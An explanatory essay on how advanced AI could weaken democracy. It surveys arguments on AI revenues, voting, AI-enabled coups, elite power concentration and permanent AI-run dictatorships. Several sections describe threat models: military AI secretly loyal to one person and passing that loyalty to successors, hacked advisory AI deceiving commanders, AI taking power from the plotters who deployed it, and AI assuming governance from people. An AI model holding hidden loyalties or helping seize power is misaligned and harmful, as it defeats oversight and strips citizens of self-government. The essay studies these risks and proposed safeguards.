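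Autocracies with similar rents also treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource rents slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman reduced child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea only reduced them from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in most Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and armed drones to remove such threats, so they think a country probably has to be a democracy already to escape the curse.

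Both sides use Norway as evidence. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy it, because it had a stable democracy and an efficient civil service with little corruption before it found oil. Goldstein and Salib argue that Norway shows a government with a huge resource income stays responsive if it needs voters' consent and private companies' help to extract the resource. These readings are compatible, and they suggest that a sound democracy has a fair chance of surviving large AI revenues, much better than a weak democracy's.

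### The reply: voters would share out the wealth

Goldstein and Salib begin by arguing that if AI put most people out of work, most voters would want redistribution, and parties would compete to offer it. Unemployment today affects a minority, whom other voters can ignore.

They also reject the prediction that an automated economy would stop producing what people want. Suppose AI companies receive 90 of a country's total income of 100 and households receive 10. If the government takes two thirds of the companies' income and gives it to households, households have 70. This is close to the situation in the United States today, where consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Businesses would still compete to sell people food and holidays, even if machines made the food and ran the hotels.

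This is a good answer to the fear that markets would stop serving people, provided that the tax is collected, but it doesn't show that people would have political power. Citizens of a Gulf monarchy can have plenty of money to spend and still be unable to remove their ruler.

Goldstein and Salib argue that taxes on AI would also give citizens political power, because citizens would own the AI. If the owners shut down production or refused to pay the taxes, the government would lose revenue, just as it does when workers strike. Redistribution would let ordinary people buy a share of the AI, so the government would depend on many owners.

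Owning shares in an AI company doesn't let people withhold its work, as workers can by striking. Someone who owns part of the company through a pension fund can't switch off part of a data centre, because the managers decide whether it runs. Wide share ownership would therefore spread the income from AI more reliably than the power to withhold AI's work. Ordinary people would have that power only if they controlled AI systems themselves.

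If a single private company owned all the AI labour, Goldstein and Salib think a democracy could easily expropriate or regulate it, because its owners would have few votes and everyone else could share the proceeds. They accept that this would slow AI-led growth. As a partial precedent, they point out that liberal countries have long kept high tax rates on their top earners.

The argument that owners could stop production whenever a government displeases them is in some tension with the argument that a government could easily expropriate them. If it could take over their data centres without trouble, their threat to stop production would be empty. And if a majority could seize a company for the public's benefit, a president could also seize it for his own.

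A country can also expropriate only the assets within its borders, so Portuguese voters could not seize a Californian company's data centres in the United States. Carvalho expects other countries to struggle even to tax such companies, because a company can hold its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its local branches so much to use it that they report little profit.

Goldstein and Salib criticise Kulveit and colleagues for saying little about who would own the AI. They list four possibilities and say democratic institutions might work extremely differently in each, but they don't work through all four. The second column of the table gives the likely effect of each on a government's revenue.

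| Who owns the AI | Whom the government would need for revenue |
|---|---|
| The government, with one dominant AGI | The few people who run and guard it |
| A handful of companies with similar AGIs, in fierce competition | The companies' owners and managers |
| Much of the population, because many cheap models can do most valuable work | Millions of taxpayers |
| Billions of AI agents, which own themselves and sell their labour to buy energy and computing power | The AI agents |

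Cheap models would be best for citizens, because the government would have to collect tax from millions of people who could hide income or refuse to pay, much as they can now. The pessimists' comparison with oil best fits AGI owned by the government. If a few companies competed, the government could play them off against each other, which would make it less dependent on each company but no more dependent on ordinary people.

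### Wages could survive while strikes lost their force

Goldstein and Salib also dispute the pessimistic argument's assumption that human work will lose its value. If AI makes most goods cheap, people may spend more of their money on things that only humans can provide, or that they prefer humans to provide. Live music and childcare are plausible examples. Wages in those jobs could rise.

People might find work even if AI were better at everything, as long as computing power was scarce. Suppose a data centre can use an hour of computing either to design drugs worth $1,000 or to do bookkeeping that would take a person ten hours. If it does the bookkeeping, it loses $1,000 of drug design to save ten hours of human work, so a bookkeeper who charges less than $100 an hour is worth hiring. If the drug work fell in value to $50, the bookkeeper could charge no more than $5 an hour.

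Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that wages could fall for this reason. Wages could also fall if AI and people competed for scarce necessities, such as energy, or if communicating with people became too slow to be worthwhile for AI systems. The economic models don't settle the matter. Drago and Laine cite simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as AI takes over the remaining tasks. In another simulation, AI remains unable to do some tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover.

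Workers could lose bargaining power even if they were still paid well. Labour has received around 60% of American GDP for over a century. If the economy grew from 100 to 1,000 while total wages stayed at 60, workers would be no poorer, but their share would fall to 6%. A general strike today would stop most production, because machines need people to run them. In the larger economy, where AI could take over the strikers' tasks, a strike might reduce output by only about 6%. Workers would have more leverage if production depended on a few tasks that only people could do, but companies would then have a strong motive to automate those tasks.

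If people's work gave them so little leverage, their influence would depend mainly on their votes.

### Whether the vote would still count

Votes can protect people who do little paid work. American pensioners are an exception to the rule that governments neglect people whose work they don't need. Poverty among older Americans fell from 30% in 1967 to 13% in 2000, and Carvalho cites research that attributes the whole fall to higher Social Security benefits. He thinks rich countries can't afford their welfare states in the long run, but also can't dismantle them, because the political consequences would be too severe.

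Pensioners are a limited exception. Younger voters support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. More importantly, pensioners live in a country where human officials make payments, human judges hear appeals, and soldiers and police accept election results.

Goldstein and Salib take most of this for granted in their reply. They call heavy taxation of an AI monopolist a "stable equilibrium within democracy", which assumes that the winner of an election takes office and that the monopolist obeys the new law. The main point in dispute is whether that would still happen once a ruler needed only the few people who control the machines.

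They discuss rulers who use AI to make human resistance impossible. They suggest that AI agents might have goals of their own, so a ruler who depended on them would have to bargain with them, and that agents with little wealth might demand redistribution. But this would mainly protect the AI agents, because the ruler could satisfy them without giving human citizens anything.

The pessimists' argument also has a gap, because automation doesn't take away people's votes. Drago and Laine predict that governments will have an incentive to slash public spending once people stop being profitable, but they also count voting among the reasons leaders look after people. A party that cut off most of the electorate would lose the next election. So their prediction requires somebody to cancel the election, rig it or ignore the result before voters can replace the government.

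Drago and Laine also argue that a country which taxed AI heavily to pay everyone an income could fall behind its rivals. This would give even an elected government a reason to limit the tax and the payments. Voters would have a reason to accept smaller payments, but they would hardly vote to receive none.

If AGI replaces office workers before robots replace soldiers and police, as Drago and Laine's remarks on robotics suggest will happen, there will be a period when most voters want redistribution and rulers still need people to enforce their orders. Voters could use that time to secure an income and to put the new machines under the control of several independent bodies. If the period lasted ten years, they would have two or three general elections to do this, but in an intelligence explosion it might be over within a single parliamentary term.

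Kulveit and colleagues describe how elections could lose their influence over government without anyone breaking the law. Ministers could rely on AI to recommend policies, draft bills and explain existing law. Voters could replace the ministers, but the new ones would rely on the same systems. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), a speculative paper, predicts a similar result, in which people still vote but AI makes the real decisions.

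Goldstein and Salib's general defence of democracy contains a partial answer, which is that voters can correct a policy without understanding it. They only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. This works if the next government can do something different, so it would help if rival parties used AI systems from different developers and kept some advisers who could work without AI.

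Goldstein and Salib admit that giving AI agents the vote could break democracy even if everyone respected the results. AI agents are easy to copy and their makers can shape their preferences, whereas people can't easily produce more voters and have little control over their children's politics. If each agent had a vote, elections would go to whoever could buy the most computing power. In a country with 50 million human voters, a company could outnumber them by running 51 million copies of an agent that shared its views.

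Goldstein and Salib propose safeguards that include denying the vote to AI that merely serves a particular person, capping the total weight of AI votes and limiting how fast AI can reproduce. They would put many of these rules in the constitution, where an ordinary majority could not change them. The simplest protection would be to give no AI a vote, but they leave open whether that would be right, partly because AI systems might have a wellbeing that matters morally.

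### Materially protected but politically powerless

Even if voters secured a generous income for everyone, they might lose control of public decisions. In November 2026, the writer Ruxandra Teslo described a future in which superintelligent AI governs, and people are safe and provided for but have little say in important public choices. She calls this transfer of authority "Handover", according to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency*.

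Teslo reports that an engineer who worked on advanced models at an AI lab expected human authority to disappear after superintelligence emerged, and thought this better than extinction. She says others in AI circles trust a superintelligence to fix the failures of politics, or see no practical way to resist one that keeps improving itself. One engineer's opinion is weak evidence of what AI companies intend, but it suggests that some people close to the technology could come to accept the loss of self-government without being forced to.

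In Teslo's scenario, power passes to an AI system, whereas Drago and Laine, like Carvalho, worry mainly about the people who control AI. Her distinction between protection and power applies to their scenarios too. It also applies to a milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people stay wealthy but have less influence over the economy and the state.

On this point Goldstein and Salib are closer to Teslo than their emphasis on redistribution might suggest. They discuss a proposal to let a superintelligent AI work out what humanity should value, and they say forcing society to obey the answer would be illiberal. In the version they consider liberal, the AI can propose policies and argue for them in public but has no special power to impose them.

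A majority could still vote to hand authority to an AI system, perhaps after years of good advice from it. Teslo objects that a permanent transfer would stop later generations from making their own choices, and that people who had given up oversight could not know whether the system was still acting in their interests. Their income would then depend on the system continuing to provide it, which is why Drago and Laine advise people to worry about any arrangement that leaves them without power, even a comfortable one.

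## How a small group could take power, with or without a coup

Votes protect citizens only as long as election winners can take office and the people with weapons obey the law. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed thousands of soldiers and officials to help or at least stand aside. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove that need.

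### Why plotters need soldiers to believe them

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He compares coups to coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. Officers don't want to get their soldiers killed for a lost cause, so they usually support whichever side they expect to win. Other writers had compared coups to battles, which the better-organised side wins, or to elections, in which officers back the side they agree with.

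Suppose an officer prefers the government to the people plotting a coup. Being on the winning side is worth 10 to her if the government survives and 6 if the plotters win, and being on the losing side is worth nothing. She does better by joining the plotters once she thinks their chance of winning is above 10/16, or about 63%. If most officers think like this, their belief that a coup has already succeeded can make it succeed, even if few of them want it.

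This is why coup plotters hurry to capture broadcasting stations and announce that the leading generals support them. It also explains how a minority can win. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Daniel Filan that a tenth of an army could prevail even if most of the rest preferred the government. That tenth would occupy the main buildings and claim wide support, and the other soldiers couldn't safely ask one another whether the claim was true.

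The same uncertainty can defeat a coup. The Soviet leaders who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes how Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they called off an attack on the parliament, and the coup collapsed.

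Officials can stop a coup too. In Berlin in March 1920, rebel soldiers installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, but civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money and workers went on strike. He gave up within a week. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually returned power to a more democratic one because so much of society had stopped cooperating.

Singh thinks that ideology and street protests have little effect on the outcome of a coup. Orbach, a historian, disagrees. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, they told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, but few believed it once they heard that Hitler was alive, because they knew how much the soldiers admired him. In Turkey in 2016, rebels broadcast from a captured television station, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds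 surrounded the tanks. Orbach also points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Even there, as Beth Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a 1967 coup failed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters.

If Singh is right, human soldiers protect democracy mainly because they expect one another to, and a clever plotter can change that expectation. But if his critics are right that some soldiers would resist even when they expected to lose, replacing soldiers with machines would remove a stronger protection than Singh's account suggests.

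### How AI could take the place of supporters

Forethought's report considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. This goes beyond AGI because it includes physical work. The report identifies three risk factors.

One way a small group could take power is through an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. This could happen without anyone intending a coup. During a crisis, an army might rush to buy robot soldiers and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority when the two conflict.

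An AI system could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve an army or a ministry. If it helped build its successors, it could pass that loyalty on to them. When the report came out, deception of this kind was crude and easy to discover, and a developer could hardly have arranged it without colleagues noticing. Davidson and his co-authors expect such loyalty to become easier to hide as AI takes over those colleagues' work.

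The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else's. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or even billions of copies of such a system. Each risk factor makes the others more dangerous. A president with that many copies could ask them how to get obedient robots into the army, and a company head could use them to hide a secret loyalty from auditors.

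### A military coup

The head of state is best placed to take control of a robot army. The army would begin by replacing some of its soldiers with robots because of tension with a rival country. This would be an ordinary purchase, and at that point the legislature could still refuse the money or attach conditions.

Somebody then has to decide whom the robots obey. A president could say that they should obey the commander-in-chief, and that drones have never checked whether an order was legal. Davidson thinks such an army would clearly go against the intention of the American constitution, but he isn't confident that the text would forbid it. At this stage judges, generals and the engineers who write the robots' instructions could still insist that the robots refuse illegal orders.

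After that, the president would be much harder to stop, and could ignore one court ruling and then another. If protesters filled the capital, robots would clear the streets, which human soldiers might have refused to do. Davidson expects the president to use no more force than necessary, to keep looking legitimate. Officials who objected would lose their jobs to AI. Any remaining human units could resist, but each would have to believe that the others would join in.

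The head of an AI company might also gain control of the same robots through a secret loyalty, and a few officials with the best hacking tools might do so by exploiting a flaw shared by many military systems. Davidson thinks controlling a tenth of the robots could be enough to take power if the rest did nothing during the crisis.

The best time to prevent a secret loyalty is before the army buys the AI, while the company's own staff can still inspect how it is built. Davidson admits that a company head who got past them would still face serious obstacles. An automated army would contain hundreds of different systems, and making all of them serve one person might be too difficult. Military reviewers would already be looking for Chinese interference. Years later, somebody might run a new test on an old copy of the model and expose the plot.

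While most soldiers are still human, the most likely leader of a coup is a military officer. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. A group of officers hacks the system so that every commander receives advice that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coup leaders have used captured radio stations for the same purpose, but commanders would trust the AI system more. They could still find out the truth by phoning one another or consulting another supplier's AI system, and their soldiers could refuse to move.

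### A private army

Companies have seldom overthrown governments. Davidson's main example is the American fruit business, which helped bring about a military coup in a poor country but relied on local soldiers. He knows of no arms manufacturer that has tried to seize power with its own weapons. A manufacturer would need trained soldiers, who are loyal to the state, and other manufacturers to join the plot. A company that made robot soldiers and had little competition could avoid both problems.

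The most likely plotter here is therefore the head of a leading AI company. In Forethought's scenario, the company first automates its own research and replaces its employees. It makes years of technological progress in months, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its head orders the robots to make tiny drones, which attack key officials and military leaders and then patrol the capital.

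Employees could stop this by refusing to help or by warning the public, but only while the company still needed them. Investors could refuse to fund it, and competition authorities could act before the company dominated industry. Once the drones existed, only the armed forces could stop them.

Large robot factories would be hard to hide. Davidson told Selcuk Gultasli, in *Tom Davidson*, that a company could improve its algorithms without outsiders noticing, but that data centres take months or years to build and already attract local protests. Robot factories would be just as visible, but they might have an innocent purpose until the company needed weapons. Forethought therefore wants governments to regulate factories according to what they could make, whatever their owners say they are for.

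A head of state could also misuse the procurement system to acquire a personal guard. That would need less industrial capacity but more cooperation from officials.

### An elected leader who removes the checks

As an army officer in 1992, Hugo Chávez led a coup attempt in Venezuela. It had wide support but failed because of a garbled message, according to Singh, as cited in The Strategy Bridge. Chávez went to prison, won the 1998 presidential election, and then weakened the courts and the legislature from inside the government. Under him and his successor, a country that had been a democracy for decades became authoritarian. Political scientists call this an executive coup, although it may have no single decisive day.

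AI could help a head of state at each stage of taking power. The leader might start by placing the most advanced AI development under a government agency, citing national security, and reserving the strongest systems for a small circle. The companies, the legislature and the courts could oppose this. If they failed to stop it, the leader could use the AI to plan campaigns, choose allies and find legal loopholes. Opponents would still have a chance at the next election, especially if they had comparable AI.

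Next the leader would replace officials with AI that always obeyed. Davidson told Gultasli that human officials would probably question or delay an order for mass surveillance, but the AI wouldn't. It might also be running the electoral commission. Cheap AI labour would let the government enforce laws it has never had enough staff to enforce, and it could enforce them only against opponents.

In Forethought's scenario, the leader finally stages a cyber attack, blames a foreign power, takes emergency powers and dissolves the legislature. By then voters and judges could do little by themselves. A human army could still refuse to support the leader, so this route is much safer for the leader if the army has been automated too.

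An elected leader would have less to hide than a company head, because each step could look like a legitimate use of office. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". He explained it by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, but the chance of both happening would be 16%. If the company and presidential routes each had an independent 16% chance, the chance of a coup by at least one route would be about 29%. He said his figure should perhaps be higher, so it is best read as a sign that he takes the risk seriously.

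### Power without a coup

Hadshar has since argued that a small group could end up in charge even if nobody staged a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, she described how a few AI companies, chip suppliers and governments might become far more capable than everyone else. Each could use the equivalent of millions of extra workers to make deals, influence public opinion and outmaneuver its rivals.

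Money would also buy more power than it does now. Today a billionaire has to find people who have the right skills and are willing to do the work, and organisations become inefficient when they grow too large. With AI, the billionaire could pay for more computing power to run more copies of the AI, then use the profits to run even more.

In her example, the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, but they rely on biased AI run by large technology companies, so the candidates approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, and voters choose whoever promises the best benefits. They are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and influence what people believe about questions such as whether AI deserves rights.

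Unlike *Gradual Disempowerment*, Hadshar expects identifiable people to gain, and she thinks they will probably be trying to.

Courts, legislatures and the press might fail to stop a small group from taking power because these institutions work at human speed. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won its first ruling in August 2024. If technology and business changed ten times as fast, as Davidson thinks possible, a case of that length would span as much change as about 38 years at the old pace, and the company might be unrecognisable by the time the judge ruled.

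Speed matters less when an institution has to approve something in advance. A company that needed a legislature's consent to deploy a new military system would have to wait, however fast its AI worked. Making it wait would be politically difficult, because the company would warn that a foreign rival was not waiting. Davidson suggests that democracies use AI themselves, for example to work out the terms of an international agreement within a day, and leave the final decision to people.

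Qureshi objected that people would distrust what AI told them about the powerful. Hadshar replied that people once had the same reasons to distrust the internet, and that events might move too fast for anyone to follow without AI. She worries especially about journalists and judges, who check power more directly than most voters do. Qureshi also pointed out that almost everyone would lose if a small group took power, including many people who are powerful now. Hadshar agrees, but doubts this will make them cooperate in time, because the powerful already act strategically and a shared danger has not stopped them before. She sees some hope in AI that helps large numbers of people organise.

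Hadshar's argument is harder to test than the coup scenarios, because no single event would confirm it. Rich companies already influence candidates and public opinion in democracies, which she considers ordinary by historical standards. Her prediction that this influence would grow depends on AI doing most or all human work.

### What the routes depend on

Forethought says its analysis makes no strong assumption about how many companies lead in AI or whether developers can make AI do what they want. That is true of the analysis as a whole, but the routes to power require different conditions.

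| Route | Likeliest plotter | Does it need a wide technical lead? | Does it need armed robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot army that openly obeys one person | Head of state | No | Yes |
| Secret loyalty in military AI | Head of an AI company | Probably, to deceive auditors | Yes |
| Hacking of military robots | Officials with the best hacking tools | Yes | Yes |
| False advice to human commanders | Senior officers | Yes, in hacking | No |
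| Private army | Head of an AI company | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual removal of checks | Head of state | No, but it would help | No, but they would help |

A wide lead may not last, because staff who move between companies take ideas with them, as Filan points out. If competitors caught up within weeks, nobody would have exclusive access for long. But Forethought expects fewer leading developers in future, because training costs are rising, AI may speed up its own development and governments may merge projects for security. Faster progress also makes a short delay matter more. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a competitor six months behind would be missing a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

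Davidson thinks even two comparable companies would reduce the danger considerably, because each could check the other's AI for secret loyalties. One company's system might control a robot while the other's could shut it down. But competition wouldn't do much against a president whose robots obeyed him openly, because his opponents might be unable to install their own AI in the army's machines, even if it was as good as his.

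Rivalry within the state could help for similar reasons. If the army, the navy and the police had separate commanders and separate AI suppliers, a plotter would have to win over or disable each of them. If they all used AI from one developer, a single flaw or secret loyalty could affect them all. Rival forces would also have to act against the plotter, and Singh's work suggests that many would first wait to see what the others did.

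The plotter also has to trust the AI. Filan argued that a company able to give its AI a secret loyalty should worry that the AI has secret goals of its own. Someone who is rich and comfortable might not accept even a one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to a machine. Davidson answered that the company could have better tests than outside auditors. An AI that passed the auditors' tests because the company had prepared it for them might still fail an unfamiliar test.

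Davidson conceded that anyone planning a coup would probably have to put AI into the army sooner than rival companies did, so fear of misbehaving AI might deter them. That fear would not stop someone who wrongly trusted the AI. Forethought expects such a coup could succeed for a while, until the AI took power from the person who staged it.

An automated army is the most demanding assumption, because it requires many capable robots as well as AGI. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, though a lower cost wouldn't make robots reliable in combat. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so a plotter doesn't need to automate the whole army. Until robots can do the work of those battalions, the most likely dangers are takeovers that need only AI that can do office work and soldiers who don't intervene,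 which suggests that elected leaders pose a greater risk than company heads.

### Safeguards, and how far they have come

Forethought proposes rules on what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to give more people the power to intervene. AI systems would have to obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI system. No one person could command enough military AI to stage a coup. The armed forces would buy AI from several independent developers, and robots would have an off switch that didn't depend on the AI's judgement. Auditors would search models for secret loyalties, with access to the training data and code as well as the finished model.

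Powerful people could try to remove these safeguards. According to the report, many of them would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even imperfect obstacles could prevent most attempts. Other powerful people would also have reasons to defend the rules, since they can't know who would win a power struggle.

Rules on AI behaviour have made visible progress. *Claude's Constitution*, which Lawfare dates to 21 January 2026, describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave. Belshaw writes in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* that Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful demonstrators, and wants it to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power even if Anthropic asks. Experiments can test whether models do refuse.

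The rule has two large gaps. First, *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it whenever it likes. This matters most when the plotter runs the company. Second, the document covers Anthropic's general-access models but not some specialised ones, and Anthropic has acknowledged that the document doesn't govern military deployments, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review.

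In the military, the limits came from contracts instead. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. Forethought had counted on a government being unable to change a supplier's terms by itself. The dispute shows that a government can still punish a supplier for insisting on those terms. Replacing the supplier with a more compliant one would remove the limits, while doing without it would leave the armed forces dependent on fewer developers.

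Progress on shared access has been mixed. In 2026, Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos from wide release because it was unusually good at hacking. The company gave early access to selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their own systems. This resembles Forethought's advice to give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, but a private company chose those people. As Davidson told Gultasli, restrictions that make sense for safety could leave a few hundred or a few thousand people in control of the strongest AI.

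Outside inspection has also begun. METR assessed how fast Anthropic was progressing, though the assessment was partly redacted. Searching for secret loyalties would be a different task, and the auditors would need to be free to report what they found.

Some safeguards would weaken one possible plotter while strengthening another. Hadshar gives the example of a well-meaning company that secretly keeps the ability to disable its AI in case a government misuses it. An audit that removed dangerous secret loyalties would remove this protection too. Government supervision of AI companies makes a coup by a company harder but gives a president more control over the companies. Forethought therefore wants information about the strongest systems to go to legislators from all the major parties as well as to the executive, so that the people supervising the companies don't all answer to the same leader.

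## Whether a dictatorship run on AI could last indefinitely

A group that seized power with AI would still have to keep it. Past dictators relied on people who could turn on them, and every dictator eventually died. AGI might let a ruler do without those people and make the ruler's death matter less to the regime's survival.

### How dictators lose power

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 316 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes those who died naturally, lost an election or handed over power under the regime's own rules. He could establish how 303 of them were removed.

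| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The insiders include ministers and party colleagues as well as army officers. One of them was Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964. The Soviet Union lasted another 27 years, so these figures are a better measure of how insecure rulers are than of how fragile their regimes are.

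Svolik argues that insiders remove so many dictators because no independent authority can hold a dictator to his agreements. His allies can stop him from taking more than his share of power only by threatening to overthrow him. But a rebellion might fail, so they sometimes let a small power grab pass. After several of these, he may be too strong for them to challenge. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi all reached this position. Stalin died of a stroke, Hussein fell to a foreign invasion, and Gaddafi fell to an uprising. Such rulers are rare, but a dictator whose ministries and police ran on AI would need fewer allies and might reach this position sooner.

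Dictators also need an army strong enough to put down an uprising, but an army that strong can depose them or stand aside while others do. In December 1989, the Romanian army stopped using force against protesters, and within three days Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest. Saddam Hussein kept a separate Republican Guard to protect himself from his regular army. Many rulers have divided their forces like this, but divided forces are less effective in a war.

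Rulers have good reason to want better protection. According to *How Tyrants Fall*, two thirds of personalist dictators, who hold power themselves rather than through a party or junta, end up in prison, in exile or dead after losing power.

### Why totalitarian regimes softened

The most oppressive regimes of the twentieth century fell or relaxed within a few decades. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether this was luck. He had very few cases to study, and he treated the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one event.

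Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and Caplan sees no sign that Germans would otherwise have overthrown Hitler. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their regimes were very secure while millions of people starved, and reform came when conditions were better, so Caplan rejects the idea that economic failure forced the regimes to change. He thinks they changed because the next leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese peasants farm for themselves. Mikhail Gorbachev began moderate reforms in the 1980s and lost control of them.

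These regimes had trouble finding committed successors because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact with the outside world, as communist Albania did, but it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind them. Caplan expects a closed regime to survive for a few generations until stronger neighbours overwhelm it. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no freer country for officials to envy and no stronger neighbour to overwhelm the regime. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, could also be stable, because people in one state would not see richer and happier people in another.

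Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make such regimes last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. A party member who hid his doubts until he reached the top was a greater danger to the regime than these dissidents. Caplan worries more about brain scans that could expose such sceptics, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive.

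His argument applies less to ordinary dictatorships. Many provide a reasonable standard of living, so they can let people travel and trade without losing the public's loyalty.

### How AI could keep a regime's goals fixed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could solve the succession problem much more thoroughly. Lock-in means that nobody, inside or outside, can change a regime or set of values any longer. They assume AI that can do physical and mental work as cheaply as any person. They claim that lock-in would then be feasible, but they don't try to show that it is likely.

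A regime would first need a record of its goals that didn't decay. It could store several copies and trust the version that most of them shared. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of being corrupted in any year, the chance of most copies being corrupted in the same year would be about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. The regime would repair damaged copies as it found them, and keep them on different continents so that one earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

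But even a perfectly preserved text won't cover questions its writers never considered. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind instead, such as a digital copy of the founder's brain or an AI system that had studied the founder's views in detail. The regime would start a fresh copy for each difficult decision, so that experience from earlier decisions couldn't change its values.

The AI would still have to learn about the current situation, and that information might influence it. The regime could therefore start several copies, give them the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. It could also regularly return its AI officials to an earlier, tested state and have other AI systems check their decisions. Inspectors could put an AI official through thousands of simulated crises and examine its internal computations for signs of disloyalty, which Stalin's secret police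 could not do to a human official. If an argument kept turning AI officials against the regime, the regime could keep them from hearing it, or even halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about keeping AI loyal than about storing information. They know of no convincing reason why total stability would be impossible, but they can't rule out every way an AI system's goals might drift. They are most confident about a regime that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate.

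A dictator might not want such a system, because it would bind him too. In 1935 the Communist International, which Stalin controlled, called for a common front against fascism. Four years later he signed a pact with Hitler. An AI guardian that enforced the 1935 policy would have stood in his way. Most dictators would probably keep the power to change the AI's goals, so their regimes' policies would still change when they changed their minds. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they could never revise.

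The idea might appeal more to a group of rulers who distrust one another. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people with different aims could jointly design AI to enforce a compromise between them. This would give a junta the independent authority that Svolik says dictatorships lack. Goldstein and Salib doubt that groups in a liberal society would choose such a permanent arrangement, since they can already make commitments through contracts, elections and legislation. Their argument is less convincing for a junta, whose members can't rely on the courts to protect them from each other.

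### Which causes of failure AGI would remove

AGI could remove the most common cause of a dictator's fall, overthrow by insiders, if the AI obeyed only the ruler and could run without human help. But until AI could maintain itself, the ruler would depend on engineers who could turn against him, as earlier dictators depended on their armies. He would find it easier to watch 200 engineers than 200,000 soldiers, but a single engineer might be able to disable the whole AI force.

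Uprisings would also become less likely to succeed, since obedient robots would keep using force, unlike the Romanian army, which stopped. Finnveden and colleagues expect a regime with overwhelming resources to watch anyone who might still pose a threat.

AGI would make assassination less useful, because an AI system could continue to pursue a dead ruler's goals. It could do the same after a ruler died of old age, and it might also speed up medical research enough to stop rulers from ageing.

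Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. The gain is small because most dictators fall before old age can remove them. A dictator with a 6% chance of being overthrown and a 2% chance of dying naturally each year would rule for 12.5 years on average. Without natural death he would rule for about 17 years, and without overthrow he would rule for 50. If AI removed both dangers, his rule would have no natural limit. Longer life could therefore matter much more to a dictator whom AI already protects from his colleagues, so Sandberg's finding doesn't necessarily contradict Caplan's emphasis on succession.

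AI officials could also read foreign news without losing faith in the regime. A closed country with AGI could do its own research instead of borrowing ideas from abroad, which would ease the dilemma Caplan describes. But if a human heir could change the AI's instructions, the regime could still end up with a reformer like Gorbachev.

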